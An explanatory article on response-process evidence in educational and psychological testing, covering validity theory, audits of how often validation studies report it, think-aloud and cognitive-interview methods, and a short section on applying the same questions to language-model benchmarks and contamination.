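# Think-aloud protocols, cognitive laboratories and other evidence of how test-takers reach their answers

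## What is response-process evidence?

Response-process evidence is information about how people reach their answers to test questions, as distinct from whether the answers are right. Researchers in educational and psychological testing gather it by having test-takers think aloud, interviewing them, timing them and recording where they look or click. They use it to judge whether a score means what its users take it to mean.

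A correct answer doesn't show how a student reached it. Suppose a test asks students to solve 3x + 7 = 22 and offers five options: 3, 5 (the correct answer), 9, 12 and 15. Anna subtracts 7 from both sides, gets 3x = 15 and divides by 3. Ben tries the options in order, getting 16 with 3 and 22 with 5, and stops there. Carla remembers the answer because she saw the same question on a practice sheet last week. Dev has run out of time and picks an option at random, which gives him a one-in-five chance of being right.

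If Dev is lucky, all four get the same mark, but their teacher can't draw the same conclusion about each of them. Anna can probably also solve 3x + 7 = 23, where the answer is not a whole number, and the same question printed without options. Ben knows what it means for a number to satisfy an equation, which is part of algebra, though perhaps not the part the question was meant to test. Without the options, he would have to search for a number that works. Carla's mark is evidence that she remembers this question, while a lucky guess by Dev is not evidence that he knows anything.

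Statistics on right and wrong answers alone cannot settle this either. Suppose that 40 students in a group of 100 can solve the equation and the other 60 guess blindly among five options. About 12 of the guessers will be right, so about 52 students will get the mark. The textbook correction for guessing subtracts a quarter of the wrong answers (48 ÷ 4 = 12) and recovers the true figure of 40. Now suppose that 20 of the 60 do what Ben did instead of guessing. There will be about 68 right answers and 32 wrong ones, and the same correction will give 60, because it counts those 20 students as able to solve the equation.

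Testing specialists call such a question an item. Its stem poses the problem, and its wrong options are called distractors. One distractor here is 15, which a student gets by subtracting 7 and forgetting to divide. The construct is the ability or trait the test's developers want to measure, here perhaps skill in solving linear equations. A response process is everything a test-taker thinks and does between reading an item and answering it. In *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments*, Ercikan and Pellegrino (2017) include both how people interpret the task and the strategies they use.

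### Validity and its five sources of evidence

Whether Ben's method matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from his score. The main reference on this point in the United States and many other countries is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Psychological Association (APA), the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publish together. The current edition dates from 2014. *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (AERA, 2024) lists the committee working on the next one.

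In *Validity*, the opening chapter, the three associations treat validity as the degree to which theory and evidence support a proposed interpretation of test scores for a given purpose. Validity is therefore a property of an interpretation, and the associations call the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. A school might interpret a score on twenty such equations as a measure of skill in algebra or as a forecast of whether a student will pass next year's course, and each interpretation needs its own support.

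That support can come from five sources: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. Sireci and Benítez (2023), in *Evidence for Test Validation*, give worked examples, several of them from the Massachusetts Adult Proficiency Tests, which measure reading and mathematics among adults in basic education. For content, expert teachers rated how well each reading item measured its objective, and 73% of the items had a median rating of at least 4 on a six-point scale. For relations to other variables, researchers compared 178 students' scores with their scores on a high school equivalency test. As one would hope, scores correlated more strongly within a subject (0.73 for reading and 0.67 for mathematics) than across subjects (0.45 to 0.50). Evidence on internal structure shows whether the items relate to one another as the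 theory of the construct predicts. Evidence on consequences includes side effects, such as teachers neglecting subjects their state does not test.

*Validity evidence based on response processes* (Padilla and Benítez, 2014) reports that the developers of the Massachusetts tests also used response times to check whether examinees were guessing without reading, not trying, or short of time, and largely rejected all three explanations. This check would catch Dev, but it would hardly separate Anna from Ben.

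Under the associations' Standard 1.12, if the case for an interpretation "depends on premises about the psychological processes or cognitive operations of test takers", developers should supply theoretical or empirical evidence for those premises. This is a fairly mild demand, because the word "theoretical" means a developer could try to meet it with a good argument and no data. The standard also covers people who score answers. For example, if judges are supposed to grade the content of an essay, someone should check that handwriting does not sway them.

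### Where the idea comes from

The *Standards* first treated response processes as a separate source of evidence in 1999. Padilla and Benítez found that the 1954, 1966 and 1974 editions did not mention response processes as a category, and that the 1985 edition placed them under construct validity.

Samuel Messick laid much of the groundwork. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) argued that validity is a single judgement about the meaning of scores and distinguished six aspects of it. The substantive aspect concerns processes, and Messick drew two demands from it. Test developers should choose tasks that sample the processes of a field as well as its topics. They should also collect evidence that test-takers engage in the processes a task is meant to call for, instead of relying on expert opinion about what the task involves. A panel of mathematics teachers would readily classify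 3x + 7 = 22 under "solving linear equations", but they would be describing what they themselves would do with it. Messick thought direct probes and models of the response process were "possibly most illuminating of all" the kinds of evidence for what a score means.

Messick also named two things that can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out something important. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside the construct raises or lowers scores. Carla benefits from construct-irrelevant easiness, because the item is familiar to her for reasons unrelated to skill. If the test's writers had put the equation in a long story about ticket prices, a good algebra student who reads English poorly would face construct-irrelevant difficulty. Ben's case is harder to classify. Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious",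 and data on Ben can't settle whether checking options belongs to algebra, because that is a decision about the construct.

Messick built on a distinction that the psychologist Susan Embretson drew in 1983 between construct representation and nomothetic span. Construct representation concerns which processes, strategies and knowledge people use to solve the items. Nomothetic span concerns how test scores relate to other measures of individual differences, such as grades or scores on other tests, and researchers study it with correlations. To study construct representation, they need methods closer to experimental psychology. In *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, Yang and Embretson list eye tracking, mathematical models of performance and experiments that vary features of the items. They give an example of a failure that also fits Ben. If people solve quantitative reasoning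 items mainly by using information from the distractors, the test does not support claims about reasoning as a general approach to problems.

The distinction matters because a test can look fine on nomothetic span even when its developers are wrong about construct representation. If every student in a school worked as Ben does, their scores would still correlate with their grades and with other mathematics tests, because students who are quick and accurate at substitution tend to be good at mathematics generally. An analyst who saw only the correlations would have no reason to suspect that the students had not solved the equations.

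Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden took this point much further in 2004. On their account, which Lin (2027) restates in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. Correlations cannot establish that, and Shepard (2016) reads their chief argument as a call for a strong theory of how examinees respond. She is not persuaded that so simple a definition is wise. Sireci and Benítez object instead that people are affected by the decisions based on scores, so evidence that a test measures the right thing is necessary but not enough. Both objections seem fair, but a claim about the attribute still requires knowing how the attribute produces the answer. It remains disputed whether that requirement is universal, as Borsboom and his colleagues imply, or applies only to certain claims, as the *Standards* state.

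### When a score needs this evidence

Claims about higher-order thinking are the clearest case. *Validity* gives the example of a test of mathematical reasoning, where it becomes important to find out whether test-takers reason about the material or follow a standard algorithm that works only for those items. The same process can count for one interpretation and against another, so the earlier verdict on the four students is reversed if the test is meant to measure reasoning. If the construct is skill in solving linear equations, Anna's method is the one the test is meant to elicit. If it is reasoning, her well-drilled routine may be the problem, and Ben, who noticed that he could check the options, has arguably done more thinking.

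New item formats are a second case. An interactive simulation has no long record of use, and a student may fail because the controls are confusing or succeed by clicking until something works. Ercikan and Pellegrino add that developers need to check whether people use built-in aids, such as dictionaries or read-aloud features, the way the designers expected.

Comparisons between groups also need response-process evidence, because people can give the same answer while interpreting the item differently. Sireci and Benítez describe interviews about a questionnaire item on the importance of family. The Spanish version used *familia*, which includes the extended family, while the Dutch version used *gezin*, which means the nuclear family. The two groups had answered about different sets of people, so the researchers concluded that their responses were not comparable.

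Some specialists would require response-process evidence in all cases. Ercikan and Pellegrino write that without support from response processes "other types of evidence have questionable value". Messick, though enthusiastic about response-process evidence, held that validity does not require any one form of evidence, and the associations say that many validity arguments make no claim about processes. A mathematical problem may have several routes to its solution, and the tester may care only whether people reach it. This more permissive view looks right as a general rule, but a tester who adopts it still has to rule out that test-takers remembered the answer, as Carla did, since remembering one answer doesn't show that they can solve the next equation. Ercikan and Pellegrino credit Michael Kane and Robert Mislevy with the related point that response-process data bear on interpretations of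 a score as a general trait as well as on interpretations that describe a process.

A tester can most easily do without response-process evidence when a test is used purely for prediction. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) distinguished construct validation from this situation, in which the investigator mainly wants to forecast some outcome, called the criterion. If a college finds that scores on a set of equations predict who will pass first-year statistics, it can use the scores without knowing how students reached their answers. Messick accepted that even a heavy reading load, which normally contaminates a test of subject knowledge, does not harm prediction if the criterion also requires reading.

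The exemption is limited, however. A forecast based on last year's students holds only while this year's students answer in much the same way. If the items leak, students recall answers instead of doing the algebra, and the correlation can fall sharply. The associations also describe an employer who uses a sophisticated reading test for a job that needs only basic literacy. Scores might correlate with job performance, but the claim that they predict it comparably for all groups of applicants would still be invalid.

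### How researchers collect it

In a think-aloud, a person says whatever comes to mind while working on an item, under instructions based on a theory of which thoughts people can report. A cognitive interview adds probes, such as asking Ben how he got 5. Test developers try out draft items in cognitive laboratories, which are sets of one-to-one sessions using either technique. Response times help researchers pick out rapid guesses, which are answers given too quickly for anyone to have read and worked on the item. Researchers can use an eye tracker to see whether a student looked at the options before working on the equation. Computer-based tests also yield process data, which are time-stamped records of clicks, keystrokes and changed answers. Researchers can build a model of the solution steps, following Embretson, and test whether it predicts how hard each item is. They can also study the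 people or programs that score the answers, to learn what those scorers respond to.

### The same question for language models

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer written questions. Many models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of items with a scoring method. The well-known MMLU benchmark, for example, covers many academic subjects. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) points out that such benchmarks measure what models produce, not how they produce it. Given a multiple-choice item that asks for x in 3x + 7 = 22, a model might do the algebra, test the options, reproduce an answer from training text that contained the item, or favour an option because of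 its place in the list. Lin counts the last two among the threats to validity for models. A reasoning trace that shows the subtraction and division in the right order does not establish which of these the model did, because the trace may not match the computation behind the answer.

How much this matters depends on the claim, as it does for students. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls it "mechanistic substitution" when a model uses statistical pattern matching in place of the psychological process that the construct presupposes. This is a serious worry for an anxiety questionnaire, because interpreting the answers usually assumes that the respondent can be anxious. It is less clearly a worry for an algebra benchmark. Few users need a model to work as Anna does, but most need it to get the next equation right, and for that purpose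 it is more important to rule out remembered answers.

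## How often do validation studies report response-process evidence?

Published validation studies seldom report response-process evidence. Several groups of researchers have reviewed the literature and recorded which of the five sources of validity evidence each study or test offers. The share offering any response-process evidence ranged from zero to just under 10% across their samples.

### Audits of tests and journal articles

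In *Sources of Validity Evidence for Educational and Psychological Tests*, Cizek, Rosenberg and Koons (2008) sampled tests from the sixteenth *Mental Measurements Yearbook*, which contains expert reviews of commercially available tests. For each test they recorded the perspective on validity, the number and kinds of sources of evidence, and how favourable the overall evaluation was. Only 1.8% of the tests had evidence on response processes. In a follow-up published in 2010, Cizek, Bowen and Church ran a word search over hundreds of papers. A word search is fast, but it can't find an interview study that doesn't use the expected phrase.

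Zumbo and Chan (2014) instead used close reading in *Validity and Validation in Social, Behavioral, and Health Sciences*, which contains 15 reviews covering more than 500 papers. Some reviews sample the articles in a journal and others sample the studies of a particular measure, but all sort the evidence by the five sources in the 1999 *Standards*. The book's closing synthesis, *Validation Practices in the Social, Behavioral, and Health Sciences* (Lyons-Thomas, Liu and Zumbo, 2014), combines their results. The table gives the synthesis's percentages for the two rarest sources.

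| What the reviewers sampled | Type | Response processes | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Social Indicators Research* | Journal | 9.5% | 0% |
| Objective Structured Clinical Examination (practical stations for medical students) | Measure | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| Mini-CEX (a supervisor rates a trainee doctor seeing a patient) | Measure | 7.7% | 15.4% |
| *Educational and Psychological Measurement* | Journal | 5% | 0% |
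| *Value in Health* | Journal | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Measure | 4.3% | 0% |
| *Journal of Sport and Exercise Psychology* | Journal | 2% | 0% |
| Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale | Measure | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| *Psychological Assessment* and *European Journal of Psychological Assessment* | Journal | 1.8% | 0% |
| Major counselling journals | Journal | 0% | 0% |
| Instruments on mattering (the sense that one matters to others) | Measure | 0% | 0% |
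| Kuder Occupational Interest Survey | Measure | 0% | 0% |
| *Journal of Educational Psychology* | Journal | 0% | 0% |
| Behavioural Regulation in Exercise Questionnaire | Measure | 0% | 0% |
| *Quality of Life Research* | Journal | 0% | 0% |
| A measure of perceived social support | Measure | 0% | 0% |
| SF-36 and WHO quality-of-life questionnaires | Measure | 0% | 0% |

Lyons-Thomas and colleagues conclude that researchers have "virtually ignored" evidence of response processes and consequences, and add that most of the reviews found none. That is true of consequences, with zeros in 13 of the 17 samples. It is a slight overstatement for response processes, since only eight samples have a zero and the median is 1.8% of papers. Evidence of internal structure, or how the items relate to one another, was much more common. In two of the three counselling samples, 95.2% of the papers reported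 it. Two of the reviews also covered articles from the 1950s and 1960s, and found that evidence of internal structure had become far more common since then.

### Why the percentages differ

Chance could explain much of the spread between fields. More than 500 papers divided among 17 samples comes to about 30 each, so a single paper moves a percentage by about three points. If 3% of papers in every field contained response-process evidence, a sample of 30 would have a probability of 0.97³⁰, or about 40%, of including none. We would then expect about seven of the 17 samples to include none, and eight did. This is only a rough check because the real samples vary in size, but it suggests that the spread is weak evidence that medical educators care more about response processes than sports psychologists do.

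The result also depends on whether the auditors count articles or tests. If researchers have published 50 articles on a questionnaire and one reports interviews with respondents, an audit of articles gives 2%, while an audit of tests counts the questionnaire as having response-process evidence. The 4.3% for the Satisfaction with Life Scale means somebody has studied how people answer it, and that study matters more than the percentage to a psychologist deciding whether to use the scale. Counted by test, four of the nine samples built around measures contain some response-process evidence.

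The reviewers in the book also differed in how they coded studies. Zumbo and Chan explain that some recorded what the original researchers claimed to have done, while others scrutinised the claims and reclassified the evidence where necessary. If a team asked patients what they took each question to mean and reported the results as content validity evidence, a reviewer who followed the team's labels would record no response-process evidence, but one who reclassified might well record some. With rates this low, a few such decisions could double or halve a percentage.

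All the samples in the book come from scholarly journals. Zumbo and Chan left out test manuals and testing companies' internal studies, partly because several organisations treat their validation work as proprietary. They had also seen a marked increase in systematic validation plans at testing agencies over the previous ten years, so journal articles may underrepresent what large programmes do. Ercikan and Pellegrino write that researchers have made progress in using response-process data to design assessments but rarely use the data to validate them. Evidence may therefore also go unreported when a developer interviews 20 students, repairs a confusing item and never presents the interviews as support for an interpretation of the scores.

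Cizek and his colleagues' audit partly checks this worry because it covers published tests instead of journal articles. Zumbo and Chan call it curious that its overall findings agree with their own. This agreement makes it harder to attribute the low figures to journals alone, though expert reviewers can hardly assess evidence that a test's publisher keeps private.

Not every interpretation of a score depends on a claim about response processes, so these percentages are not failure rates. A fairer audit would count only the studies whose interpretations depend on such a claim. The share reporting response-process evidence would probably still be low, since it is hard to believe that more than nine in ten validation studies could do without evidence of how people understood the questions.

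### Reasons for the gap

The most obvious explanation is the amount of work involved. As Lyons-Thomas and colleagues note, researchers running a think-aloud study must hold one-to-one sessions, transcribe them and code the transcripts before analysing the results. To study internal structure, they need only the answers they already have. Software has also turned factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that vary together, from an arduous job into "point and click". Many journals also require evidence of internal structure.

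Academic incentives also favour validity evidence that takes less work to collect. Zumbo and Chan say that funders, journal policies and academic review committees discourage extensive validation work. In their experience, many validation papers read as by-products of other research, written because the researchers happened to have data that could serve as validity evidence. Such a study will often include a correlation with another questionnaire, but it is much less likely to include interviews, because researchers have to plan those before collecting the data.

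There is also confusion about what researchers ought to do. Specialists disagree on what response-process data are, and often define them by the technique that produced them. Zumbo and Chan found that most validation studies follow no theory of validity, and they quote Lorrie Shepard's 1993 remark that practitioners who find the task insurmountable come to think "a little bit of evidence of whatever type will suffice". After the 1999 *Standards* appeared, leading experts met to choose validation studies for others to imitate, but could not agree on any. As a modest remedy, Zumbo has his students draw a grid with the five sources of validity evidence as columns and the intended uses of the test as rows, so that an empty column is at least visible.

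The audits counted evidence without testing any of these explanations, and Lyons-Thomas and colleagues call for research into the causes. Cost probably explains much of the neglect of interviews, but it is a weaker reason for ignoring response times, which a computer-based test can record at almost no expense.

### A cheaper way to test how people understand items

Wolf, Ihm, Maul and Taves have tried to make part of this work more routine. In *The Response-Process-Evaluation Method* (2025), they argue that cognitive interviews and web probing (putting similar questions to people online) lack clear rules for retesting a revised item and documenting the improvement. Both can also be hard to carry out with large samples. Their method is for survey items, and it works in rounds:

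1. The developers state how they intend people to interpret each item, what they will use it for, and which population it is meant for.
2. They collect feedback from members of that population on how they interpret the item.
3. They compare these interpretations with the intended one and work out the percentage of participants who understood the item as intended.
4. They revise items that people misread and test the new versions, so that they can measure whether the wording has improved.
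5. They publish a validation report for each item, giving the intended interpretation and use, the population, the percentage, examples of what participants took the item to mean, and any common misinterpretations.

Spanish and Dutch respondents had understood the questionnaire item about the importance of family in different ways. Suppose the developers mean the nuclear family, and 120 of 200 participants describe it that way, while most of the others include cousins and grandparents. The item scores 60%. The developers then change "your family" to "your partner, parents, children, brothers and sisters", and 184 of 200 understand it as intended, or 92%. The report would include the second figure and a warning to later users about the remaining misreadings.

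A large sample makes such a percentage usable. If eight out of ten interviewees understand an item, the estimate is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 10), or about 13 percentage points. With 200 participants, the standard error falls to about 3 points, which is precise enough to distinguish a real improvement from chance. Wolf and colleagues also compared the method empirically with cognitive interviewing, on both data quality and the resources each used.

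The headline percentage covers only interpretation, which is one part of a response process. Anna solved 3x + 7 = 22 by algebra and Ben by trying the options, but both understood that they had to find x. An item report could show 100% agreement on what the question means even if half the class avoided the algebra. This matters less for an attitude survey, where the main danger is often that people misunderstand the question.

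### What the review of AI benchmarks counted

There is no comparable percentage for language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, is the nearest thing to an audit. It began with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model cut them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers settled on 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The reviewers then answered a fixed set of questions about each article, covering the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

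The reviewers asked whether the authors had assessed the validity of their own benchmark, and 53.4% had presented some evidence for it. The reviewers did not ask specifically about evidence of how models reach their answers. The 53.4% is therefore not comparable to the 1.8% for human tests, because it covers evidence of any kind, including an argument that the tasks resemble real work. It is also rather unreliable, since two reviewers who independently coded the same 46 papers agreed on this question only 54% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random choices would produce.

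The reviewers also recorded something more closely related to process, which was whether the scoring method needed access to the model itself or only to its responses. The tallies were 32 and 422, which add up to slightly more than the number of articles. Neither is a count of process evidence. Access to the model can mean reading its logits, the numerical scores from which it derives the probability of each possible next piece of text. A benchmark might use these only to see which of five options a model rates highest, which is still a way of marking the answer. A benchmark that graded every step of a written solution could do so from the responses alone.

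About a third of the articles (35.2%) compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) extends that approach to 56 benchmarks. It adapts convergent and discriminant validity, under which scores should agree with measures of the same thing and diverge from measures of different things. Under the *Standards*, such comparisons count as evidence on relations to other variables. A set of benchmarks could agree closely because models had memorised the answers to all of them.

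Bean and colleagues say that for many abilities, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is right. They make this point in their advice on contamination, which occurs when benchmark questions end up in a model's training text. They recommend testing for contamination and keeping some questions unpublished. They also want developers to analyse errors to see whether models fail because they lack the intended ability or for another reason, such as a demanding answer format.

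Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, as their worked example. Its developers had published no error analysis. When other researchers tested models on a new set of similar problems, scores dropped significantly, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. A teacher could likewise catch Carla, who had seen the equation on a practice sheet, by changing 22 to 25 and asking her again.

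## How are verbal reports collected?

A verbal report is concurrent if the person gives it while working on an item, and retrospective if they give it afterwards. The timing and wording of the researcher's request affect how trustworthy the report is. Much of the standard advice goes back to Ericsson and Simon (1980). *Verbal Reports as Data* argues that a psychologist who records what people say needs a theory of how people come to say it, just as a physicist who weighs things needs at least a rudimentary theory of the balance.

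### What people can report

Their theory is based on a distinction between two kinds of memory. Short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar units. Long-term memory holds far more but is slower to search. People can report the contents of short-term memory directly. They must first retrieve anything else from long-term memory, if they stored it at all, or work it out.

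While Anna solves 3x + 7 = 22, her short-term memory might hold "22", "minus", "7" and then "15", all of which she can say aloud. But if she simply remembered that 22 − 7 is 15, she can't say how she knew it, because only the result of that retrieval reaches short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon make the same point by comparing 3 + 4, which gives people almost nothing to report, with 17 × 45, which gives them intermediate products such as 315.

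They distinguish three levels of verbalisation, according to how much a person has to do to turn a thought into speech:

- **Level 1.** The thought is already in words. Anna is saying "twenty-two minus seven, fifteen" to herself, and now says it out loud.
- **Level 2.** The thought has another form, and the person puts it into words. Anna pictures the 7 crossing the equals sign, and says "the seven goes over to the other side".
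- **Level 3.** The person has to select, infer or add something. The interviewer wants a reason for every step, so Anna says "I subtract seven because I have to do the same to both sides". She may have been following a habit and never thought about the reason until someone asked.

The model predicts that Level 1 reports don't change the course or speed of thinking. Level 2 reports should slow people down without changing the course of their thinking, and may have gaps because people busy with a problem won't always stop to put their thoughts into words. Level 3 reports can change the thinking itself. In one experiment, people who had to justify each move in a puzzle solved it in fewer moves.

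Even a good report will be incomplete. Ericsson and Simon expect people to report steps that last a second or two, but not faster ones, and practice makes many steps faster. A student who has solved hundreds of equations may look at this one and say only "five". Carla, who remembers the answer from a practice sheet, may say the same, so a short report may not show whether a student used fluent algebra or memory. Ben's method is easier to identify, since he will probably say something like "three gives sixteen, too small". Wang (2011), in *Evaluating the Consistency of Verbal Reports and the Use of Cognitive Models*, notes that people may also stop talking when a task overloads their memory, and that earlier research favours unfamiliar tasks of moderate difficulty.

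The model predicts that people report accurately what they attended to, but make errors when asked about things they never attended to, because they have to guess. Ericsson and Simon used this prediction to answer Nisbett and Wilson, who had found that people were poor at identifying what had influenced their behaviour.

Ericsson and Simon still judged each report by how easily a person could have produced the same words without going through the process it describes. A student who says "yes" when asked whether she used a subgoal could easily be guessing, while one who mentions a specific and relevant subgoal unprompted probably used it. By this standard, a retrospective report on 3x + 7 = 22 is rather weak evidence, because the textbook method is so familiar that Ben could recite it without having used it. Reports are more convincing when an item can be solved in many ways and the student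 describes an unusual one.

### A think-aloud session

In Wang's study, two interviewers met 71 Grade 12 students in Alberta, one at a time, in a quiet room at school. Each student worked through 15 multiple-choice items from the province's mathematics examination.

The interviewer read every student the same script. Using it, the interviewer asked students to say everything they thought from first seeing a question until they gave an answer, without planning or explaining their words. The script included the line "Just act as if you are alone in the room speaking to yourself." These instructions are meant to keep students at Levels 1 and 2, because a student who starts explaining has moved to Level 3.

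Students then warmed up by multiplying 24 by 36, which has enough steps to give them something to say. They practised thinking aloud and then recalling what they had thought. Once the real items began, the interviewer mostly kept quiet. If a student fell silent, the interviewer said they were just interested in the student's thoughts and asked the student to keep talking. After each answer, the student recalled how they had solved the item.

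Each session took between 45 minutes and an hour, and the interviewers recorded the audio. Wang discarded two of the 71 sessions, one because the student mumbled throughout and the other because a fire alarm went off. Audio recordings also don't capture what students write. For *Gathering Response Process Data for a Problem-Solving Measure through Whole-Class Think Alouds* (2021), Bostic, Sondergeld and colleagues pointed a video camera at each third-grader's paper and asked the children not to erase their work unless they had to.

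### When to ask

A concurrent report preserves the order of the steps, including false starts that a student might later forget or leave out. Its main drawback is that the student has to work on the task and talk at the same time. Wang's review of earlier comparisons suggests that concurrent and retrospective reports also capture different material. Taylor and Dionne found that people thinking aloud mentioned more of the actions they were taking, while people looking back said more about their strategies and beliefs. Kuusela and Paul found more task-relevant statements in concurrent reports, but thought retrospective reports were better at revealing the final choice.

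An immediate retrospective report lets the student work in silence and describe her thinking as soon as she finishes. Some of what she attended to is still in short-term memory, and the rest is recent. Wang cites a later estimate by Ericsson and Simon that people can recall their thinking accurately after tasks lasting between half a second and ten seconds. That would cover many students' work on 3x + 7 = 22, but not a word problem that takes five minutes. The first request for a report may surprise students, but they will expect one from the second item onwards and may work differently as a result.

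To see how well the two kinds of report agree, Wang had raters match each report to one of four solution paths that test developers had drawn up for the item, or to none. On the strictest comparison, more than half the students gave matching reports on 13 of the 15 items. This overstates the agreement, because a student who followed none of the expected paths on either occasion also counted as a match. On the first item, 42 of 69 students matched, but 18 of them had shown no expected path either time, so only 24 (35%) recognisably described the same path twice. Even that agreement is hard to interpret, since the students had just given the first account and could repeat it.

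For longer tasks, researchers can replay a recording of the student's work and ask what she was thinking at each point. Ericsson and Simon accept that context can help people retrieve things from long-term memory, so a replay should help with a task like a ten-minute simulation, which nobody could recall step by step. But the replay also shows the student what she did. If she sees herself cross out a line, she can work out a plausible reason without remembering the real one. The most informative parts of her report are thoughts she could not have inferred from the recording, such as an option she considered but never clicked.

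Interviewing people once, after many items, is the cheapest method, and it cannot affect how they work if they don't know the interview is coming. Ericsson and Simon trust it least. People confuse similar items in memory, and a question like "How did you do these?" encourages them to describe a general approach. They may generalise from the few items they remember, redo one and describe that, or say how such problems ought to be solved. If Ben used algebra on 16 equations and tried the answer options on four, he might well say "I did the algebra", which is true of most of the items but leaves out the four the researcher needs to know about.

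Asking about particular occasions helps. Ericsson and Simon point to Flanagan's critical incident technique, in which interviewers asked pilots back from combat to think of one occasion when they had felt strong vertigo, and then to describe what they had seen, heard or felt.

### Think-alouds and cognitive interviews

A think-aloud works well when a person has to solve something step by step, but less well for finding out what the person took the question to mean. Someone asked how important their family is may say "very" within a second, which gives the researcher little thinking to hear. Survey researchers often face this problem. They borrowed the think-aloud from cognitive psychology, as Garas, Blair and Conrad (2003) note in *Inside the Black Box*, and added the probes that make it a cognitive interview.

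Jacqueline Leighton, a psychologist at the University of Alberta, wants testing specialists to keep the two methods apart. In *Digital Module 12* (Leighton and Lehman, 2020), a training course, she and Blair Lehman teach that think-aloud interviews measure problem solving and cognitive labs measure comprehension. (They use "cognitive lab" for sessions that others would call cognitive interviews.)

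According to Leighton, the purpose of the interview determines what the interviewer may say. Problem solving takes place in working memory, where people hold and manipulate information, and a question in the middle of it can steer the solution. An interviewer studying problem solving should therefore do little more than remind the student to keep talking. Understanding draws on long-term memory and is less fleeting, so an interviewer studying comprehension can ask people to rephrase the stem, define a word or expand on an answer.

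Many studies need both thinking aloud and interviewer questions. Suppose the developers of an algebra item worry that some students read 3x as a two-digit number beginning with 3. An interviewer who asks "What does 3x mean?" at the start may alert students to their mistake. It is safer to let students finish the item while thinking aloud and ask the question afterwards.

Practice is less tidy than this division suggests. *Cognitive Interviews* (2025), a review of cognitive interviews used to develop health questionnaires, reports that practitioners agree on the basic principles and aims but vary considerably in how they conduct the interviews.

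### Neutral and leading probes

A neutral probe asks for information without suggesting what it should be. A leading probe contains a possible answer.

| What the interviewer wants | Neutral probe | Leading probe |
|---|---|---|
| To keep Anna talking | "Please keep talking." | "What will you subtract first?" |
| To learn how Ben got 5 | "Tell me everything you remember thinking." | "Did you try out the options?" |
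| To learn how someone understood "your family" | "Whom did you have in mind?" | "Were you unsure whether to count your cousins?" |

If Ben mentions the options unprompted, that is better evidence than a "yes" to the leading question, even though both replies have the same content. A leading probe can also affect later items, because Ben now knows that trying the options is a possible method and that it interests the interviewer. Ericsson and Simon are especially wary of probes with a fixed list of answers. If none of the answers fits what someone was thinking, they may pick one anyway, and the researcher can't tell from the reply.

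Survey researchers have studied how often probing leads to reports of problems that don't exist. In *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews* (2004), Conrad and Blair proposed experiments to test whether the interviews identify problems reliably and whether the repairs to the questions work. They then ran one and described it in *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews* (2009). One group of interviewers could probe only about things respondents had explicitly said, while another could probe whenever they thought it appropriate. The interviewers judged where their own respondents had run into problems, and independent judges listened to all the interviews and did the same.

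Agreement was low overall. The restricted interviewers found fewer potential problems, but the judges agreed about them more often. When interviewers in either group probed beyond what a respondent had said, they tended to see problems that most of the judges did not, which Conrad and Blair call false alarms. The term is reasonable, but a majority of judges can also be wrong, and an interviewer in the room may notice a puzzled look that a recording of the conversation does not capture.

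Developers therefore risk either missing real problems or fixing imaginary ones. Restricting the probes seems sensible when a needless revision would be harmful, as with a question that a survey has used for decades. A few false alarms do less harm with a first draft. The judges also reached fairly consistent conclusions about which questions most needed repair, even though they disagreed about individual reports. A pattern across interviews is therefore more trustworthy than any single remark.

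Small samples make such patterns hard to see. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample size for cognitive interview pretesting*, modelled the chance of finding a problem from how common it is and how likely an interview is to reveal it. For example, if a wording problem affects one respondent in ten and the interview reveals it half the time, each interview has a 5% chance of finding it. Ten interviews would miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and fifty would miss it about 8% of the time. In their empirical simulation, larger samples consistently revealed serious problems that small ones had missed.

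### What the interviewer's presence does

Interviewers can also affect reports without asking a leading question. Wang describes a 1990 experiment in which Stephen Norris used a critical thinking test to compare four ways of eliciting reports with a silent control group. None of the four changed performance. However, male and female students did equally well with one interviewer, while the male students did significantly better with the other. The experiment does not show what the second interviewer did differently.

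In 2013, Leighton tested whether students perform worse in front of an expert. *The Effects of Cognitive Ability, Motivation and Perception of Interview* (Lutsyk, 2019) reports that students in this study gave fewer correct answers when the interviewer claimed expertise in the subject, and that their retrospective reports also changed. The students did not become measurably more nervous, so anxiety is not an obvious explanation.

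Wang's thesis, from the same research project, shows that the interviewers' introductions differed in only one sentence. Some students were told that the interviewer's area of expertise was mathematics, some that it was not, and a third group was told nothing about it. Wang found no effect on the agreement between concurrent and retrospective reports, but with only 23 students in each group, the comparison could have missed anything but a fairly large difference. The two findings are compatible in any case, because a student facing an expert might choose a worse method and then describe it the same way twice. Consistent reports therefore do not rule out an influence from the interviewer.

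The findings on item difficulty are harder to reconcile. Leighton concluded that items that are too easy or too difficult may make the two reports less consistent. Wang compared five easy items, which more than 70% of examinees had answered correctly, with five moderate items and five difficult ones, which fewer than 40% had answered correctly. Difficulty made no significant difference to consistency under any of four scoring rules, though higher-achieving students were more consistent than the others under three of them. Since both analyses come from one project, the disagreement may have more to do with how consistency was scored than with the students.

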